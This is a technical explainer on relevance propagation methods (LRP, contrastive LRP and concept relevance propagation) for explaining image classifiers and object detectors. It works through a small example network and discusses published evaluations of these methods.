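# Contrastive and concept relevance propagation: ranking the internal paths that activate a learned concept

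## How relevance is passed backwards through a network

Relevance propagation is a family of methods for explaining what a neural network computed from a particular input. Each method takes a single number inside the network, such as the score for the class "dog", and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the units that produced it, until every unit has a share. The result is usually a heatmap, an image in which colour marks each pixel's share. Relevance propagation can also explain the response of a unit inside the network. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a unit in VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, that responds to fur. The same methods can show which earlier units made it respond and how much each one contributed.

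Contrastive relevance propagation and concept relevance propagation both modify layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Contrastive relevance propagation subtracts the relevance for competing targets from the relevance for the target of interest. Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues (2019) used that name in *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector* for a way of explaining a system that finds objects in images. Concept relevance propagation, from Achtibat and colleagues, lets relevance flow only through hidden units that somebody has chosen to stand for a concept. Achtibat and colleagues abbreviate their method to CRP, but *BSED* (2023), a later paper on object detectors, uses CRP for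 the contrastive method.

### Activations, channels and a small network

A neural network consists of layers of units. In the forward pass, the ordinary computation from input to output, each unit i holds a number, its activation aᵢ. The connection from unit i to a unit j in the next layer has a weight wᵢⱼ, and the contribution of i to j is the product of the two:

zᵢⱼ = aᵢ wᵢⱼ

Unit j adds up the contributions that reach it, usually with a constant called the bias, to get a sum zⱼ. A fixed non-linear function then turns this sum into the activation aⱼ. In image classifiers, this function is most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

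Most layers of an image classifier are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel. The fur unit is a whole channel, number 274 in one of the later layers of VGG-16. Its label comes from looking at twelve image segments, shown by Achtibat and colleagues, for which this channel has the highest relevance to the prediction "dog". The segments come from images not used in training.

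Calling channel 274 "the fur concept" assumes that one channel encodes one concept. Achtibat and colleagues make this assumption in most of their experiments, but acknowledge that in general a concept may be spread over a set of filters. Their results also show that one filter can respond to several different things. Filter 361 in a related network responds to the white lettering of watermarks, the whiskers of a puma and the threads of a spider's web. The assumption is still a convenient starting point because it allows a concept to be represented by a single number in a calculation.

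A network small enough to work through by hand makes the rest easier to follow. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, both equal to 1, and no biases. Above the inputs sit three lower units, then two concept units, c and d, then two output scores:

- a1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 = 2, a2 = x2 = 1 and a3 = x1 = 1
- c = 2·a1 + a2 − a3 = 4 and d = a1 + 2·a3 = 4
- dog = c + 0.5·d = 6 and cat = 0.25·c + d = 5

Every hidden unit has a ReLU, which has no effect here because all the sums are positive. We can think of c as the fur channel and d as a second concept that matters more for a cat than for a dog. The network's output is 6 for "dog" and 5 for "cat".

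### Dividing the score

A backward pass needs a seed, the value and place at which it starts. For the question "why dog?" the seed is the dog score, 6. From there LRP moves down one layer at a time. Suppose unit j already has relevance Rⱼ. Its lower neighbour i then receives a relevance message in proportion to what i contributed in the forward pass:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

A lower unit usually feeds several units above it, so it collects several messages, and its relevance is their sum:

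Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

In the example, c contributed 4 of the 6 points for "dog" and d contributed 2, so those are their relevances. The activation of c is the sum of 4 from a1, 1 from a2 and −1 from a3. The relevance of c happens to equal its activation, so its messages are also 4, 1 and −1. The activation of d is also 4, but its relevance is only 2. a1 and a3 each supplied half of d's activation, so each receives a message of 1.

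Adding up the messages gives a relevance of 5 for a1, 1 for a2 and 0 for a3. After one more backward step, x1 has a relevance of 3.75 and x2 has 2.25.

The relevances in each of these layers add up to 6. This property, called conservation, holds because LRP divides each unit's relevance Rⱼ using fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ that sum to one. Bach and colleagues point out that once Rⱼ is known, dividing it depends only on the contributions to zⱼ, not on the non-linear function. The method therefore needs no derivative and works even for functions that have none.

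Biases make conservation slightly inexact. If c had a bias of 1, its sum would be 5, and one fifth of its relevance would go to the bias instead of to any unit below. Partly for this reason, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, describes conservation as approximate in practice.

Conservation does not guarantee that the shares are right. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many different solutions can satisfy, and they show with a counterexample that not all of these are acceptable. The counterexample divides a linear classifier's score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, even for inputs that lowered it. Applied to c, this method would give a3 a relevance of about +0.67, although a3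 lowers c. The proportional rule above avoids this because it keeps the sign of each contribution relative to the sum. Bach and colleagues also mention a further constraint, that a larger contribution should get at least as large a share. Such constraints narrow the choice but still leave more than one solution.

Their own experiments tested whether the heatmaps looked sensible. In one, they trained a classifier to tell image tiles with polygons from tiles that were empty or held only circles. The heatmaps were positive near polygons, weakly negative near circles and close to zero elsewhere, although the training labels carried no information about position. They also ran LRP on a network with 1,000 object categories, to check that it worked on a deep model they had not trained themselves. Plausible heatmaps are decent evidence that relevance lands in the right part of a picture, but much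 weaker evidence about which hidden units it passed through on the way.

### Variants of the rule

The plain proportional rule, often written LRP-0, can produce very large messages when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 5 from one neighbour and −4.9 from another, its sum is 0.1, and its messages to them are 50 and −49 times its own relevance. The epsilon rule of Bach and colleagues limits these messages by adding a small constant, epsilon, to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. An epsilon of 0.1 would halve both messages here. However, some relevance is lost to the constant at every unit, and with a very large epsilon all of it is lost. Samek and colleagues consider this partly a benefit, since the units that lose most are those whose inputs were weak or contradictory.

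Other variants treat support and opposition differently. The gamma rule, which Samek and colleagues credit to *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* by Montavon, Binder and colleagues, replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if positive and zero otherwise. Positive connections then count for more and negative ones for less. As gamma grows without limit, the rule approaches one that uses only positive weights. This positive-only rule is strictly defined by positive contributions, but the two definitions agree after a ReLU because no activation is negative. The positive-only rule is also a special case of the alpha-beta rule in the 2015 paper, which normalises positive and negative contributions separately and then weights the two groups by hand.

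The difference shows up clearly in the concept unit c, with its relevance of 4:

| Rule applied at c | Message to a1 | Message to a2 | Message to a3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | 3.56 | 0.89 | −0.44 | 4 (before rounding) |
| Positive weights only | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 4 |

An epsilon of 1 is far too large for real use and serves only to make the loss visible. The last row, which uses the positive-only rule, no longer shows that a3 suppresses c. Applying that rule throughout the network gives a3 a relevance of 1 for "dog" and a2 a relevance of 0.8, the reverse of their order under the basic rule. Any ranking of units or paths therefore depends on the rule used.

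Samek and colleagues justify discarding negative evidence as a way to reduce noise. In a deep network, the gradient changes erratically from one input to the next, and the basic rule follows the gradient closely, so its heatmaps become speckled. Samek and colleagues recommend the basic rule only for simple functions such as the topmost layers, the epsilon rule for fully connected layers and the highest convolutional layers, and a preference for positive contributions in the remaining convolutional layers, where the separate effect of each pixel is hard to determine. In practice, people mix rules. For a picture of a rooster, they use epsilon in the last two layers and the positive-only rule below them, and most of the relevance lands on the head and comb.

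Deep Taylor decomposition also offers a theoretical argument for these choices. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by a linear one. Samek and colleagues apply this to each unit separately and recover most of the LRP rules, each from a different reference point. The basic rule corresponds to a reference point at the origin, where every lower activation is zero, and epsilon moves the point closer to the actual data. This makes the rules look less arbitrary, but someone still has to choose the reference point, and the alpha-beta rule fits this derivation only in its positive-only form.

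### When LRP is just gradient times input

For one important class of networks, the basic rule reduces to a more familiar method, gradient times input. This method multiplies an activation by the gradient of a score with respect to that activation, which is the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes slightly.

Suppose the relevance of every unit j in some layer equals its activation times its gradient, Rⱼ = aⱼGⱼ, as it does at the output, where the gradient of the score with respect to itself is 1. The message from j to a lower unit i is then (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) aⱼGⱼ. With a ReLU, an active unit has aⱼ = zⱼ, so the message simplifies to aᵢwᵢⱼGⱼ. An inactive unit passes back neither relevance nor gradient. Summing the messages over the active units j gives Rᵢ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼGⱼ, and by the chain rule Σⱼ wᵢⱼGⱼ is the gradient Gᵢ. Therefore Rᵢ = aᵢGᵢ, and the same argument applies to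 each layer below.

In the example, the dog score is 2.5·a1 + a2 in terms of the lower units, because the two effects of a3 cancel. Its gradients with respect to a1, a2 and a3 are therefore 2.5, 1 and 0. Multiplying these by the activations 2, 1 and 1 gives 5, 1 and 0, the same relevances as before.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove more generally that LRP with the epsilon rule equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope of each non-linear function f. For ReLU, the ratio equals the slope, apart from the tiny effect of epsilon. For tanh, an S-shaped function through the origin, the ratio is the average slope between zero and z, which is still reasonable. The sigmoid equals one half at zero, so the ratio is far from the slope when z is near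 zero. At z = 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that, as a result, attributions in networks trained on handwritten digits were concentrated on a few pixels and were no longer meaningful.

This result means that in a ReLU network, the basic rule describes only how the score would respond if the network behaved as a linear function around the current input. Anything more that LRP offers must come from its other rules or from controlling where relevance may flow, as concept relevance propagation does.

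The result also let Ancona and colleagues run LRP in ordinary deep-learning software with a few lines of code, by overriding the gradient of the non-linear functions. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) use a similar shortcut for language models in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

By then LRP had spread well beyond the image classifiers of 2015. Arras and colleagues list extensions to recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and to state space models, a newer alternative. Each new architecture had operations that the original rules did not cover, such as attention and normalisation, and these needed new rules. Samek and colleagues applied LRP to a model that answers questions about pictures, dividing relevance between the words of the question and the image. Dreyer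 (2023) later adapted concept relevance propagation to models that outline or locate objects, in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection*.

### Paths

A heatmap, or a list of relevances for hidden units, reports totals. For the question about fur the totals are often too coarse, because a lower unit can influence the score in several ways at once. A path is a chain of connected units, one per layer, from a lower unit up to the target. The relevance of a path is the seed multiplied by the fraction that each step hands down. For a path from i through j to a target k it is

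(zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

Substituting the formula for Rⱼ into the sum of messages for Rᵢ gives one such product for every j, so the relevance of a unit is the sum of the relevances of all paths that lead up from it. The same substitution extends this to more layers. Ancona and colleagues write the modified gradient in the same form, as a sum over all paths between two units of the product of the factors along each path.

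The paths can also extend down to the inputs. Four complete paths run from an input through a1 to "dog". Through c, the path from x1 carries a relevance of 3 and the path from x2 carries 1. Through d, they carry 0.75 and 0.25. The four values add up to 5, the relevance of a1. As long as no relevance is lost below a unit, extending the paths splits the unit's relevance into smaller parts without changing the total.

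*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) expresses the same idea with matrices. LRP assigns a factor to each connection, just as the chain rule of calculus assigns a derivative, and multiplying the matrices of successive layers sums over the paths. The paper defines a method as conserving relevance if every column of its matrix sums to 1. For the step below the concept units in the example, the column for c (1, 0.25 and −0.25) and the column for d (0.5, 0 and 0.5) both sum to 1. Multiplying the first column by 4 and the second by 2, then adding the results, gives back 5, 1 and 0.

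The zero for a3 shows why we need to look at paths. It is the sum of −1 along the path through c and +1 along the path through d. Unit a3 is the only one in its layer that suppresses the fur channel, but someone who reads only the unit totals would conclude that it has nothing to do with the dog score, and might leave it out when explaining how the network recognises fur.

### Checking by intervention

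Relevance is calculated from a single forward pass through the unmodified network. Two kinds of experiment change something in the network and measure the result, which makes them the natural way to check any claim about relevance.

Ablation means setting a unit or a connection to zero or another fixed value to see what changes. Achtibat and colleagues took a photograph of a safe with a watermark on it and ablated the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark, one after another. They concluded that these filters helped the classification but were not decisive.

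Activation patching means replacing an activation with its value from another input and measuring the effect on the output. In the example, the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1 gives a1 = 0.5. Replacing a1 = 2 in the original run with 0.5 lowers the dog score from 6 to 2.25.

Relevance and ablation agree in the small network as long as the changes are small enough. Setting a1 to zero lowers the "dog" score by 5 points, setting a2 to zero lowers it by 1, and setting a3 to zero leaves it unchanged, in line with their relevances. Ablating a1 and a2 together, however, lowers the score by 5 points, not 6, because the sum at c falls to −1 and the ReLU replaces it with zero. Ancona and colleagues describe the same difficulty in real networks, where the result of removing features depends strongly on how many are removed at once. They also note that ablation can take hours for a single image, while a method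 like LRP needs one forward and one backward pass.

Ablating a3's connections one at a time is more informative than ablating the whole unit. Removing the connection from a3 to c raises the dog score to 7, and removing the one from a3 to d lowers it to 5. These changes correspond to the path values of −1 through c and +1 through d, which cancelled in a3's total.

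## Contrastive relevance: what favours one target over another

Some LRP rules produce almost the same heatmap for "dog" as for "cat" on the same image, though the two should differ if the network relies on different evidence for each. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the positive-only rule to VGG-16 and made heatmaps of one picture for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". With both heatmaps scaled to the range from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of the absolute differences) was 0.000371.

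They found the same thing across 200 images when they compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class. Their similarity score, which equals 1 for identical heatmaps, was very close to 1 for the affected rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. A heatmap that ignores the class may still show where the main object is, but it cannot explain why the network preferred "dog" to "cat".

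### Why the heatmaps become alike

In the matrix form of LRP, each column lists the fractions of one upper unit's relevance that go to the units below. Under the positive-only rule, no fraction is negative and every column sums to 1. The relevance pattern in the next layer down is therefore a weighted average of the columns, and averaging makes different patterns more similar.

This already happens in the small network from the previous section. In the table, each class starts with a seed of 1, which the positive-only rule propagates through every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional.

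| Units | Relevance for "dog" | Relevance for "cat" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, d | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.65 |
| a1, a2, a3 | 0.70, 0.13, 0.17 | 0.56, 0.04, 0.40 | 0.92 |
| x1, x2 | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.98 |

The basic rule gives similarities of 0.65, 0.86 and 0.96, so a network this small only hints at the difference between the rules.

For deep networks, Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an endless sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one. The theorem requires that the matrices approach a limit, and that this limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. A rank-one matrix has the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. Multiplying it by any seed v gives

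Cv = (γᵀv) c

and γᵀv is a single number. The seed can change the size of the heatmap or flip its sign, but the pattern is always c. Normalising the heatmap for display then removes the size as well.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the theorem describes only a tendency, and Sixt and colleagues measured how strong it is. They propagated two random relevance vectors down from the top of a network and compared them along the way. For nearly every modified rule they tested, the cosine similarity between the two vectors reached at least 0.99. With the positive-only rule, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network.

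The theorem covers the positive-only rule under all its names, including its use in deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation. It does not cover the alpha-beta rule with some weight on negative contributions, but the most common setting, α = 2 and β = 1, also converged in the experiments. The basic rule did not converge, as expected from its equivalence to gradient times input. Neither did DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing from DeepLIFT, it converged too, which is good evidence that discarding or separating negative relevance causes the convergence.

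Using different rules in different layers, which is the usual practice, helps only partly. Sixt and colleagues tested the basic rule in the final dense layers with the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the choice of class could make whole regions of the heatmap stronger or weaker but could not bring out different details within a region. On ResNet-50, a deeper network whose last layers pool the whole image, the heatmaps still converged globally.

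Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, instead attributed the failure to the ReLUs and the max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small region. Relevance can reach only the units that survived these operations, whatever class the backward pass starts from. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and they seem to be right, because the basic rule passes relevance through the same surviving units and its heatmaps still change with the class.

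Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a broader account that includes guided backpropagation and RectGrad, two gradient-based methods that the rank-one theorem does not cover. They argue that all these methods filter out negative terms, which pulls the result towards the input image. They prove this for a random network with one hidden layer and enough units, where the result is approximately the image itself. For trained, deep networks they rely on experiments. The two accounts use different mathematics, but both attribute the problem to removing negative terms.

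### Dog minus cat

A direct way to make relevance depend on the class is to start from the difference between two scores. In the example, this puts a seed of 6 at "dog" and −5 at "cat", or 1 in total. The basic rule then gives these relevances:

| Unit | "Dog" | "Cat" | "Dog" minus "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| d | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| a1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| a2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| a3 | 0 | 1.75 | −1.75 |

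The relevances of the concept units sum to 1, and so do those of the lower units, so conservation holds for the score difference. Subtracting at the outputs and running one backward pass gives the same numbers as running two passes and subtracting at the end, because each step only multiplies and adds relevances.

A negative value now means that a concept or unit supports "cat" more than "dog". The concept d contributes 2 points to "dog" and 4 to "cat", so it favours "cat" by 2. Ablation confirms this, since setting d to zero lowers the "dog" score to 4 and the "cat" score to 1, and the lead of "dog" grows by 2, from 1 to 3. Unit a3 had a total of zero for "dog", but it favours "cat" by 1.75. Setting it to zero lowers only the "cat" score, to 3.25, so the lead grows by 1.75.

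### Contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues' method, contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation, makes one heatmap for the target and a second for an opposing signal, roughly "not a zebra" when the target is "zebra". It then subtracts the second heatmap from the first and sets negative values to zero.

They build the opposing signal in two ways. One is to divide the target's score equally among all the other classes and propagate it from there. In the small network, "cat" is the only other class, so it receives a seed of 6. With the positive-only rule throughout, x1 and x2 have relevances of 4.15 and 1.85 in the target heatmap, and 4.92 and 1.08 in the opposing heatmap. The difference is −0.77 for x1 and +0.77 for x2, and clipping leaves 0 and 0.77. Under this rule, x1 supplies more than two thirds of the "dog" score, but its final relevance is 0 because it is even more relevant to "cat".

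The other way is to reverse the sign of every weight into the target from the layer below. The positive-only rule then follows the connections that originally counted against the target. This method needs no other classes, but in the small network it produces no opposing signal, because c and d both have positive weights into "dog".

Gu and colleagues tried both versions on VGG-16 with pictures containing zebras and elephants. Plain LRP marked both animals whichever class they chose as the target, whereas the contrastive heatmaps for "zebra" marked only the zebras. Sixt and colleagues accept that subtraction makes heatmaps more sensitive to the class but object that it does not reduce the convergence. Both signals start with the same total, so subtracting two fully converged heatmaps would leave nothing. The method enlarges whatever small difference remains after the signals pass through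 the network.

For a larger test, Gu and colleagues used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One measure was the pointing game, which checks whether the strongest part of a heatmap falls inside a box drawn by people around the object. They made it harder by keeping a chosen percentage of the heatmap's total relevance and counting a hit only if the area they kept lay inside the box. They plotted the results as curves but did not tabulate them. Both contrastive versions scored well above plain LRP at every percentage, on VGG-16 and on AlexNet, an older classifier. Guided backpropagation scored higher still at some percentages on VGG-16.

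The other measure was an ablation. They found the pixel with the highest relevance for the correct class, replaced a 9 × 9 patch around it with average values from the dataset, and recorded how far the activation for that class dropped:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
| Gradient | 0.1716 | 0.3760 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |
| Plain LRP | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
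| Contrast with all other classes | 0.2093 | 0.3844 |
| Contrast with reversed weights | 0.2030 | 0.3913 |

The better contrastive version improves on plain LRP by about 29 percent on AlexNet, but by only about 5 percent on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation's top score on VGG-16 is also suspicious. Sixt and colleagues found that its heatmaps stay the same when the last layer is randomised, so they can hardly depend on which class is being explained. The target in this test is always the correct class, and most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a method can do well just by finding that object.

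### Contrast in object detectors

Tsunakawa and colleagues met the same problem in SSD, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector. SSD lays default boxes of several sizes and shapes over the image. For each box, it predicts a class and offsets that move or resize the box to fit the object (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, *Explaining What Machines See*, 2025). An explanation therefore has to deal with two different kinds of output.

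For a class, contrastive relevance propagation starts with a seed of 1, regardless of the class's score. It applies the positive-only rule at the classification layer and subtracts the average relevance for the other classes. It then uses the positive-only rule from there down to the input. In the small network, c receives 4/6 for "dog" and 1/5 for "cat", so its contrastive relevance for "dog" is +0.467. The concept d receives 2/6 and 4/5, which gives −0.467. One layer down, the contrastive relevance is 0.14 for a1, 0.093 for a2 and −0.233 for a3.

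These values sum to zero because both sides of the subtraction start with 1. They therefore no longer measure the size of a score or of a score difference. If we doubled the weights into "dog", its score would rise from 6 to 12, but the contrastive relevances would stay the same. The dog-minus-cat seed would reflect the change, giving c a relevance of 7 and d a relevance of 0.

If every layer uses the same rule, this recipe and the first version by Gu and colleagues give values that differ only by a constant factor before clipping. Multiplying 0.14, 0.093 and −0.233 by the dog score of 6 gives the values their method would assign to the lower units at that stage. Tsunakawa and colleagues keep the negative values instead of clipping them, so their heatmaps also show what favours the other classes.

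Box offsets need a further step because they can be negative. The sign of a horizontal offset determines which way the centre of the box moves. Tsunakawa and colleagues use the positive-only rule at the output for positive offsets and a negative-only rule, which gives relevance to the units that lowered the offset, for negative ones. If two units contribute 0.2 and −0.5 to an offset of −0.3, the negative-only rule gives relevance to the second unit, whereas the positive-only rule would give it to the first, which opposed the movement. The method then subtracts the average class-specific relevance over all classes, so that the remaining relevance reflects what matters more for the box than for recognising objects in general.

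One test of contrastive relevance used an already trained SSD detector and images from Pascal VOC 2012, a standard detection dataset. In one image, the detector mistook a dog for a sheep. Comparing the heatmaps for the two classes and then masking the sheep values below the 85th percentile left the regions that most favoured "sheep". In another case, the detector wrongly moved a box left and up while making it wider and taller, and each of these four offsets had its own heatmap.

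The evidence in their conference presentation consists of such error analyses of individual cases. The heatmaps suggest what misled the detector, but confirming it would require altering the marked regions and running the detector again to see whether its prediction changed from sheep to dog.

*Heatmap-based explanation of YOLOv5 object detection with layer-wise relevance propagation* (Karasmanoglou, Antonakakis and Zervakis, 2022) later adapted relevance propagation to YOLO, a family of detectors that predicts boxes and classes for each cell of a grid. According to *BSED*, the method counts only relevance that starts near the target's box and belongs to the target's class. The accompanying code, *yolo-heatmaps*, extends the method to the newer YOLOv8 and makes the contrast between classes optional.

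*BSED* criticises the restriction to the neighbourhood of the box because useful clues may lie further away. In its example, other cars inside the box receive as much relevance as the car being explained, while that car's side window is marked as unimportant. This is a single picture from a paper that proposes a rival method, but the relevance given to the other cars is easy to explain, because subtracting the relevance for other classes does not separate two objects of the same class.

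### The choice of the contrast class

With two classes, only one contrast is possible. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and in an average over the other 999, each has about a thousandth of the weight. A close rival such as "cat" therefore has little effect on the average, and the heatmap shows what distinguishes a dog from a typical class. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations for similar classes remain similar, as we would expect from such an average.

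Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to giving every other class the same weight. They agree that some contrast is necessary, since plain LRP gives high relevance to a unit that supports two classes equally, even though that unit does not help distinguish them. But subtracting the other classes equally can also cancel the relevance of a unit that strongly supports the target, if other classes use it too. In their toy network, the hidden unit most closely tied to the target gets zero relevance, and the relevance goes to the wrong input.

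Adding a third class, "wolf", to the small network shows how this happens. Its score is c, the fur channel, which equals 4, so all the relevance for "wolf" goes to c. The average relevance of c over "cat" and "wolf" is now 0.6, and the contrastive relevance of c for "dog" falls from 0.467 to 0.067. The fur channel still supplies 4 of the dog score's 6 points, but a reader of the contrastive result would think that fur hardly mattered.

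Iwana and colleagues propose to weight the other classes by how probable the network considers them. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Their seed is the gradient of the target's probability pₜ with respect to each score:

- pₜ(1 − pₜ) for the target
- −pₜpₙ for every other class n

These seeds also sum to zero, but the strongest rival classes receive most of the subtraction. In the example, the probabilities for dog, cat and wolf are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so "cat" receives 73 percent of the subtraction and "wolf" 27 percent. Scaled to a seed of 1 at "dog", the relevance of c is 0.25. This is better than 0.067, although much of the evidence shared with "wolf" still cancels. With only two classes, the remedy changes only the scale.

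Their tests also address the weakness in the earlier ablation. Besides the correct class, they tested the class to which VGG-16 gave the second-highest probability, which is often a smaller object or something in the background. They masked the patch most relevant to this class, and the class's probability fell most when they chose the patch with their own method, at every patch size from 1 to 9 pixels. When they chose it with plain LRP, the probability rose, presumably because the patch lay on the main object. This is more convincing evidence of class sensitivity than the test with the correct class, where Guided Grad-CAM, which isn't based on LRP, did slightly better for patches of 5 pixels or more.

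In the pointing game, the softmax version beat the other LRP methods, but it beat Guided Grad-CAM only when at least 67 percent of the heatmap's energy remained. It did poorly when the target filled the whole image. It also failed when the target was a minor part of the scene, such as chocolate sauce, because the competing classes overwhelmed it.

The masking tests are somewhat circular. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), which examines a related method, notes that a pass starting from a probability should obviously do better than one starting from a score when the measure is that same probability. Iwana and colleagues also measure the drop in probability, so their comparison somewhat favours their own seed.

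Testing whether a method is sensitive to the class requires choosing which classes to contrast. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes comparing explanations for the most and least likely classes, or for the predicted class and a random one. Neither comparison reveals much about how the method handles close rivals. Low similarity between the heatmaps is also weak evidence of class sensitivity on its own, since two heatmaps of random noise would differ as well.

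The contrast can also come from other images. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) compares the relevance of concepts across similar images to explain why a classifier prefers one class to another. Its explanations were shorter and less diffuse when they used highly relevant concepts than when they used less relevant ones.

### Contrast and hidden units

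The contrastive methods for classifiers and detectors explain outputs, usually with a map of pixels. Gu and colleagues also applied theirs to eight hidden units in the first dense layer of VGG-16, using a picture of a toyshop. Plain LRP gave nearly the same heatmap for all eight units, while the contrastive heatmaps picked out different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda. The researchers used the version with reversed weights because the other units in a layer do not together represent the opposite of one unit. When they masked the most relevant patch for a unit, that unit's activation often dropped the most, although many active units shared the same heatmap.

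Even there, the result is a map of the image for each unit. Gu et al., Tsunakawa et al. and Iwana et al. did not score the routes through the intermediate layers. A seed made of two scores works for any pair of outputs, including two candidate next words in a language model, and one could also contrast two hidden concepts. But a contrast between outputs reveals nothing new about what activates a particular concept. With the dog-minus-cat seed, c has relevance 3 instead of 4 and passes down 3, 0.75 and −0.75 instead of 4, 1 and −1. The proportions are the same, so the units that feed the fur channel keep the same order.

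## Concept relevance propagation: sending relevance through one chosen concept

A heatmap for "dog" combines the evidence from every hidden channel, because LRP adds up the messages from all the units above at each layer. A bright patch on the dog's head could therefore come from a channel that responds to eyes, from the fur channel, or from both. Achtibat and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) separate these contributions by letting relevance continue only through the hidden channels they want to study.

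To explain "dog", LRP starts with the dog score and gives every other output a seed of zero. If it started with all the outputs together, the heatmap wouldn't be specific to any class. Concept relevance propagation extends this kind of masking to the inside of the network.

### The calculation

The condition set, written θ, lists the units through which relevance may pass, layer by layer. With an output and one hidden channel on the list, the method runs as follows:

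1. Run the forward pass and store the activations.
2. Place the seed at the chosen output.
3. Apply the LRP rules down to the layer that contains the concept.
4. Set the relevance of every channel outside the condition set to zero.
5. Continue with the LRP rules down to the input.

In the small network, we can condition on "dog" and c, the fur channel. The seed of 6 splits into 4 for c and 2 for d, and the mask deletes the 2. Then c passes 4 to a1, 1 to a2 and −1 to a3. Unit a1 divides its 4 into 3 for x1 and 1 for x2, a2 passes its 1 to x2, and a3 passes its −1 to x1. Both inputs end up with 2.

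The ordinary pass for "dog" gave 3.75 to x1 and 2.25 to x2. But the two inputs matter equally for the part of the score that runs through fur, because x1 both activates c through a1 and suppresses it through a3.

Achtibat and colleagues write the masked message as

Rᵢ←ⱼ(x | θ ∪ θₗ) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Σₖ δⱼₖ · Rⱼ(x | θ)

Here x is the input, θ contains the conditions from the layers above, and θₗ contains those for the layer of unit j. The sum runs over every k in θₗ, and δⱼₖ is 1 if j and k are the same unit and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore 1 if j is in θₗ and 0 if it isn't. In a layer without conditions, every unit counts as being in θₗ, and the formula becomes the ordinary LRP message.

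In a convolutional layer, the mask applies to whole channels. If the fur channel is on the list, the mask keeps the relevance at all its positions and removes it from every channel not on the list.

Unlike ablation, masking leaves the forward pass unchanged, so d keeps its activation of 4 and the dog score is still 6. The mask only determines which part of that score the backward pass goes on to divide.

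### How conditions combine

The table shows the relevance of the lower units and inputs for several condition sets, all under the basic rule.

| Condition set | a1 | a2 | a3 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| "dog", c | 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| "dog", d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| "dog", c, a1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| "dog", c, a3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Relevance adds across channels in the same layer, so the rows for c and d sum to the row for "dog", and a condition set that lists both c and d gives that row in a single pass. Conditions in successive layers are more restrictive, because relevance has to pass through a listed unit in each layer. The fourth row keeps only the relevance that flows from "dog" through c and then through a1. A condition set that lists one unit in every layer selects a single path.

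Achtibat and colleagues compare these two cases to a logical OR within a layer and a logical AND across layers. The comparison is useful but loose. With the OR, listing c and d together gives a3 a relevance of 0, although each channel alone gives it a nonzero value. The AND applies to the path that relevance takes. Two concepts from the same layer can both be essential to a prediction, but no single path runs through both, so the method cannot compute relevance that depends on both at once.

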